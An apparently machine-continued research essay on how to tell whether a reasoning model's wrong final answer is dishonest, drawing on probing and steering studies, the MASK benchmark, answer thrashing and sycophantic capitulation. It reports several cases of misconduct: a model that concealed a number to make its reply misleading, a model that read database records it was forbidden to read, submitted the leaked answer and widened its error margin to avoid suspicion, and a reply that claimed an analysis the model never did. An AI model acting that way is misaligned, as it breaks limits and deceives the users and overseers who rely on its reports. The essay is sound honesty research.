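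A probe's score at a single token is too unstable for judging one trace. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, used probes to predict harmful replies and mathematical errors. When a probe read one token at a time, its score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. A gap of 0.2 between the scores for 18 and 15 could therefore be noise. Combining activations from many tokens gave steadier scores, but combining the whole trace up to 15 would also include the passage about 18. It would be better to combine only the tokens from each candidate's own passage.

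The study would have to be fairly large. R1-Distill-Llama-8B got about 11% of its MATH test problems wrong, or roughly 56 of 491. If 14% of those traces contained a right answer, as in Zhou and colleagues' eight-run study, there would be only eight to examine. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 65% from 50% would take about 85 such traces.

### Information that the model uses

Even a clear result would show only that a probe can decode the information. Researchers train probes with an answer key, so a probe can learn to combine signals that the model never combines. Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers and improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's usual answer. This improvement shows that an outside program can use the information, but not that the model does.

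Zhang and colleagues read the activations at the last layer, which adds to this doubt. In a standard language model, the last layer's output is used only to choose the next token, and later tokens have no direct access to it. The same information may exist in earlier layers, where it could influence later reasoning, but a probe on the last layer cannot show that it does.

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and observe what happens. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a very small model they had trained to play the number game CountDown. The model wrote out each step and marked each point where it backtracked. By the end of the trace, a probe could predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94.

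They then steered the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its activations while it works. The patterns came from probes, the average difference between right and wrong traces, and optimising directly for right answers. None consistently improved accuracy. In the main comparison, on 256 problems, the best setting corrected five wrong answers but made three right ones wrong. A pattern taken from probes and applied to all the model's attention heads corrected three and made seven wrong.

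Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a pattern for Ouro-RLTT, and none consistently raised its success rate. The patterns did change the output in both studies, so they were not simply too weak to have an effect.

However, accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a model does use an internal signal that means "this answer is correct". Strengthening the signal while the model considers 15 would not change the answer to 18. It might make the model stop checking and keep 15, which would lower accuracy even though the signal was working normally.

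A better test would measure whether the model keeps its current answer. Researchers could strengthen the signal just after the model writes 18, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it ends on 18. As a control, they would repeat this with a random pattern of the same size. If the model uses the signal to decide when an answer is good enough, strengthening it should also make the model keep wrong candidates more often, and weakening it should make the model reopen answers it would normally accept.

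Researchers could also remove the signal. If this shrinks the model's normal tendency to keep right answers more often than wrong ones, the signal was helping the model choose. If nothing changes, the model may not use the signal, or it may recover the same information from the text.

Copying activations between runs would test the dropped answer more directly. Suppose that from the same point after 18, the model sometimes keeps 18 and sometimes ends on 15. Researchers could copy the activations at a later step, such as the end of the list of divisors, from a run that kept 18 into one that was about to drop it. If the second run then kept 18 more often than after a copy from another failed run, something in those activations affects the choice. The researchers would need to find the same effect on problems with other answers to show that this was information about correctness and not just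 a tendency to write "18".

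## When is a wrong final answer dishonest?

Even if a probe showed that a model's activations still favoured 18 when it answered 15, the answer might not be dishonest. An answer is dishonest only if it conflicts with what the model believes when it answers, and a probe may decode information that plays no part in that belief.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone else to accept it as true, and inaccuracy as having a false belief. For example, 180 has 18 divisors. A model that believes it has 15 and answers 15 is honest but inaccurate. If the model answered 18 to mislead the user while still believing the number was 15, it would be lying, even though 18 is correct.

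Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief purely by its behaviour, as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to lie, as long as that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

In one study, researchers collected 1,500 scenarios in which a model has some reason to state a falsehood, for example because it is writing publicity for a client. Outside the scenario, they asked the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers disagreed, they recorded that the model had no belief on the matter and did not count its statement as a lie. Their automated verdicts agreed with hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier statements, its answers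 matched their verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Developers still use the test. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the model lied slightly more often than Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5 but less often than the other models compared.

MASK does not transfer directly to abandoned answers. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that might change a model's belief, such as those offering new evidence, but changing beliefs is much of what a reasoning trace does. Suppose a model sincerely concludes 18 in 80% of its attempts at the divisor problem and 15 in the rest. It will answer three neutral questions consistently about 52% of the time, nearly always with 18. If its next attempt ends on the other number, the test will record a lie. This would happen in about 11% of tests, even though the model believed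 each answer when it gave it. For a reasoning model, researchers need to measure belief at the end of the trace that produced the answer.

Intent is also harder to establish in a mathematics problem, which usually offers no motive to mislead. Ren and colleagues built such a motive into each scenario and did not test for intent separately. Some tests do not require intent at all. In one from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model first says whether a made-up concept exists and is later asked how people typically apply it. Anthropic counts the model as dishonest if it first says the concept does not exist and later answers as if it did. That standard is reasonable for two replies to a user, but applied to a reasoning trace, it would make every change of mind dishonest.

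### Whether an answer in a trace is an assertion

Asserting something means presenting it as true to someone who may rely on it, while proposing a hypothesis only suggests that it is worth checking. In the bare version of the divisor trace, "maybe 18?" is a hypothesis. In the worked version, the model presents 18 as the result of a calculation but then starts a check, so the conclusion is still provisional.

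An answer in a reasoning trace is not clearly an assertion to the user, because the model writes the trace before its reply and, as Ren and colleagues note, outsiders cannot always read it. A model that writes 18 in its trace and 15 in its reply has therefore not told the user two different things. The 18 matters only as evidence of what the model believed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the model worded it. Ding and colleagues similarly counted only solutions that a model had stated as its own conclusion and supported.

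A forced answer is weaker evidence of belief than a firmly stated conclusion, because the model has to answer even if it has no view. A model also claims more in some final answers than in others. If the instructions allow only a single number, a model that writes 15 claims little more than that 15 is its best answer. If it writes "I checked this by listing the divisors, and the answer is 15", it also makes a claim about its reasoning, which could be false even if the number is right.

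### When the belief changed before the reply

In the worked version of the trace, the answer 15 is an honest error if the faulty list changed the model's belief. Models often seem to abandon correct answers this way, since the model had explicitly rejected the correct answer in most of the cases that Zhou, Ling and colleagues examined.

A wrong final answer is not dishonest just because the model had poor grounds for its new belief. A model that rejects a correct answer because of something it imagined seeing on the screen is unreliable, but its answer is sincere if the model believes the observation was real.

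Pressure from a user can also change a model's belief. In tests described in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false. The paper attributes this to models treating a user's doubt as evidence that their answer was wrong.

It can be reasonable for a model to change its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Suppose a model answers 18, giving it a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%, and users question wrong answers twice as often as right ones. After the question, the probability of 18 should fall to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%, so the model should switch to 15. But a model could also switch to please the user, and we can't tell which happened by counting changed answers.

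### When the reply hides doubt

A model that gives 15 a probability of 45% and 18 a probability of 35% is honest if it answers "probably 15, though it could be 18". If it says the answer is definitely 15, it misstates its confidence. The wording is at fault, not the choice of 15, since even a calibrated model will drop some correct answers. MASK does not measure this kind of failure because Ren and colleagues excluded lies of omission.

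Anthropic found many such replies when it reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes for Claude Opus 5. In the clearest concerning pattern, the model gave final answers with more confidence than its reasoning supported, mostly on mathematics problems. Anthropic does not report how often this happened.

In one episode, the model had to choose the option that matched the unfolded faces of a cube. It wrote in its trace that the answer to this sort of puzzle was commonly B and that it would go with B because the picture was unclear. In its reply, it said that only one option kept the diagonal lines consistent at the shared edges. The trace contained no such analysis, so the reply misrepresented how the model had reached its answer and how sure it was.

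If a model only guessed the correct answer, 18, it did not suppress knowledge of it by giving 15 as its final answer. But if 15 was also a guess and the reply presents it as the result of a calculation, the reply is misleading, even if 18 never appeared in the trace.

### When the reply contradicts a conclusion the model still holds

The answers most likely to be lies are those that conflict with a conclusion the model has not given up. Anthropic found a few in the Opus 5 training data. In one, the model was estimating how likely a program was to compile. It repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its trace, then answered 0.82 without explanation. Most such mismatches involved numerical estimates or readings from figures, and the differences were often small. A model would gain little by lying about a difference of 0.03, so it seems more likely that the model miswrote the number.

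A case from Anthropic's monitoring of internal use is more serious. Opus 5 was answering a multiple-choice question about net working capital (a company's liquid assets minus its short-term debts). It calculated 5,700 − 2,400 = 3,300, but that was not among the options. It then tried to guess the answer key and chose option J, which was about 3,600. In its trace, it noted that including 2,400 would reveal the inconsistency, and decided to leave it out. Its reply gave the formula and a result of about $3,600.

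The model may have sincerely thought the examiner wanted J, so choosing J was not necessarily a lie. But it lied about the calculation by presenting 3,600 as the result of the subtraction when it knew otherwise, and by removing the number that would have let the reader notice. Anthropic saw misleading answers this severe or worse in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

A model can be dishonest in the same way when its answer is right. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to its task, 0.917, in database records it had been told not to read. It submitted that value without saying where it came from and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. Internal features that Anthropic associates with avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version of the model.

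In both cases, the model wrote about how its reply would look to a reader and changed it to mislead that reader. A trace that reaches 18 but ends on 15 usually contains nothing like this.

### Answer thrashing

Anthropic calls it answer thrashing when a model switches back and forth between two answers and cannot reliably write the one it means to give. The triangle problem in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is an example. After reaching −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, the model wrote 48, corrected itself, wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", and made the same mistake several more times. At one point it wrote that it would type 48 in its reply because its fingers were possessed. The reply derived S = 24 but gave 48 as the final answer.

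Training had rewarded 48 because the answer key was wrong. To find the internal feature behind the 48, Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces an output back through the features that contributed to it. Anthropic also ran an activation oracle, which describes a model's activations in words, on a token in the problem statement. The oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer was 48.

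This suggests that two processes produced different answers. One recognised the problem and recalled 48, the number that training had rewarded, while the other worked through the algebra and got 24. The feature promoting 48 was active before the calculation began, so the model did not choose 48 only after finding that the answer was 24.

It is hard to call the wrong answer a lie. The correct working appeared directly above it, so any reader could see the conflict, and the trace contains no plan to make the user believe 48. The closest human comparison is a slip of the tongue, such as saying one name when you mean another.

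There is some evidence that the answer may have been dishonest. Training had rewarded 48, so a model that wanted the reward would have a motive to give that answer while believing 24 was correct. The model also announced that it would type 48, which could be read as a decision to do so. But it repeatedly tried to write 24 and described the 48 as something it could not prevent, which counts against this reading.

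Under MASK's definition of belief, the model might have no belief to compare with its final answer. If researchers asked this model for the area three times without letting it reason, it could well recall 48 each time, but if they let it reason, its answers might alternate, and Ren and colleagues would record no belief. The definition works for facts that a model recalls consistently, but here recall and calculation give different answers.

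Later cases show that thrashing can have causes other than a wrong answer key. Training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview included thrashing over variable names in code, and Anthropic now attributes the behaviour more broadly to memorised sequences. In one numerical case, the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts although it had worked out that the answer was 405 or 810. The model usually recovered and gave the right output in its reply, but it occasionally returned an empty answer.

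Anthropic also averaged the model's activations over 40 episodes. Patterns associated with negative emotions such as outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong word, stayed high during the thrashing and fell once it recovered. This fits the idea that the model detected each mistake, unlike a model that has come to believe the wrong answer. But the patterns may partly reflect the angry text the model was writing.

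Thrashing is far too rare to explain most abandoned correct answers. Anthropic estimates that it occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts for Mythos Preview, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6. Zhou, Rong and Lin's 1.5B model abandoned a correct answer in 3.4% of its traces, roughly 100 times the Opus 4.6 rate, though on different tasks. Anthropic saw no distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6.

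### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong reply

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, studied a conflict between trace and reply that may be more common. They asked models a question, then challenged the answer eight times in the same conversation without offering new evidence. The challenges, in random order, included "Are you sure?", appeals to expert opinion and suggestions of specific wrong answers.

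After each challenge, a language model read the new trace and reported which option the reasoning had reached. It saw neither the question nor the correct answer. Li and colleagues call it unfaithful capitulation when the reasoning ends on the right answer but the reply gives a wrong one. In one example, Qwen3-32B had correctly chosen option C for a question about tonsils. After a single "Are you sure?", it worked through the question again and concluded in its trace that the answer was C, but replied D.

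Their main measure is the share of first wrong replies that followed a trace with the right conclusion, counting only questions that the model had initially answered correctly. On multiple-choice tests, this share was about 50% for Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and 13% to 15% with it off. The last column of the table multiplies the share by the proportion of questions on which the model's answer flipped from right to wrong.

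| Test and mode | Questions that flipped | First flips after correct reasoning | Such flips, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency, thinking | 12.0% | 50.7% | 6.1% |
| MT-Consistency, no thinking | 30.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking | 17.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, no thinking | 37.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

Thinking raised the rate of unfaithful capitulation by only two or three percentage points, although Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning causes the gap between what the model works out and what it answers. Thinking mainly prevented other flips, which fell from 26% to 6% of questions on MT-Consistency, a test of general knowledge, and from 32% to 9% on MMLU-Pro. Unfaithful capitulation rose to 50% of all flips mostly because other flips became rarer.

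The output format could also contribute. Gemma-4-31B, which wrote its reasoning in the reply itself, had shares of 19% and 22%. A model that states its conclusion just before its answer has less opportunity to contradict itself than one that finishes a separate trace before starting its reply. On GSM8K, where the answer is the last number in a calculation, the share for Qwen3-32B with thinking was 32% (eight of 25 flips). Most work on abandoned correct answers uses mathematics problems, to which the 50% figure may not apply.

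Li and colleagues checked the labels by giving the same traces to GPT-4o. In the 100 cases of unfaithful capitulation, it found the same conclusion in 86, a different one in one, and no clear conclusion in 13. It found a conclusion in all 100 comparison traces where both the reasoning and the reply were right. Some of the unfaithful capitulation traces were therefore less decisive than the label suggests.

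Both judges read at most 6,000 characters of each trace. If the cut removed the end of longer traces, some models may have switched answers in the part that neither judge saw. Agreement between the judges would not reveal this. Li and colleagues report that the user's wrong suggestion sometimes entered the trace late.

They also measured the probability of each option immediately after the trace, before the model wrote its answer. The right option was still the most probable in 84% of the 80 cases of unfaithful capitulation, with an average probability of 0.82.

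Some wrong letters could also be accidents. Language models often choose each token at random in proportion to its probability. If the model did so here, a probability of 0.82 for the right letter would mean a wrong one 18% of the time. Even when the reasoning and the reply were both right, the right letter's probability averaged 0.96. If errors were independent, a 4% error rate per reply would produce at least one wrong letter over eight rounds in 28% of conversations. That is more than the 12% to 18% of questions that flipped at all in thinking mode. But random errors alone would not depend on what the user said, and Li and colleagues found the harm concentrated in rounds where the user suggested a specific wrong answer.

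The sample for this measurement also included 197 cases in which the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but the reply was right. These cases show that replies also depart from the reasoning in ways that help the user, which a tendency to give in to the user's pressure would not explain. Li and colleagues do not present the sample as a measure of how common each mismatch is.

Li and colleagues tried having the model rewrite its reply to match the trace whenever the two disagreed. On MT-Consistency, this corrected 13% of the replies it was applied to and made 56% worse. They attribute the harm to traces that mention both the right option and the user's wrong suggestion. Some of the harm may also have come from cases where the reply was right and the reasoning was wrong, since always following the trace would make those replies wrong.

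### Which chance-hit objections this study escapes

The study avoids several weaknesses of ordinary counts of abandoned answers. It counts only one conclusion per trace, so a long trace that mentions many answers is not counted as correct just because one of them is right. It also uses questions the model had answered correctly before being challenged. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a random guess in the trace would be right only about 10% of the time, far below the observed 50%.

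The right answer could have been a guess, though. The model could then have seen its guess in the conversation and defended it in later traces. Repeating the question in a new conversation would show whether the model could find the answer again without seeing its earlier answer.

In unfaithful capitulation, the conclusion also comes at the end of the reasoning, which leaves little time for an honest change of mind. This makes it a better candidate for dishonesty than a case where the model dropped an answer thousands of tokens before its reply. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a partial separation between reasoning and answer, not as a clear case of a model knowingly lying. In the tonsil example, the published part of the trace defends C and contains no plan to reply D.

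### The evidence each charge needs

A reply can overstate the model's confidence whether or not the model knew the right answer, so objections about chance hits don't rule out this charge. Researchers would test it by comparing the certainty expressed in the reply with how often the model is right in similar cases, and with any doubts it wrote in the trace. They would test whether a reply misdescribes the reasoning by looking for claimed steps that are missing from the trace. Because a model can do some work without writing it down, the evidence is strongest when the trace contradicts the claim, for example when the model wrote that it was guessing.

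In a smaller number of cases, the model may still have answered against its own belief, but showing this requires measuring that belief at the end of the trace. Researchers could keep the finished reasoning, ask in several neutral ways which answer the model thinks is right, and look for consistent replies. They would need to vary the wording because a forced answer may just repeat the last number in the text. In the worked version of the divisor trace, an answer of 15 to all these questions would point to an honest error.

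Researchers should also regenerate the original reply many times from the same point to rule out slips. If the model wrote a wrong letter by accident 18% of the time, 10 or more of 20 replies would be wrong in only about 0.1% of tests. A mismatch that recurred in most of the replies would need another explanation, but it might not be a lie, since a memorised answer such as 48 could recur just as often.

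To call the answer a lie, researchers would also need evidence of intent. They could vary the model's incentive, for instance by having the user suggest 15 in some conversations and no answer in others. If the model's neutral answer stayed at 18 but it replied 15 only when the user favoured 15, that would suggest it was telling users what they wanted to hear. A model might also deliberately underperform to appear less capable than it is. A written plan to mislead the reader, like the decision to leave out the 2,400, is more direct evidence, but a model may not write its plan in the trace.
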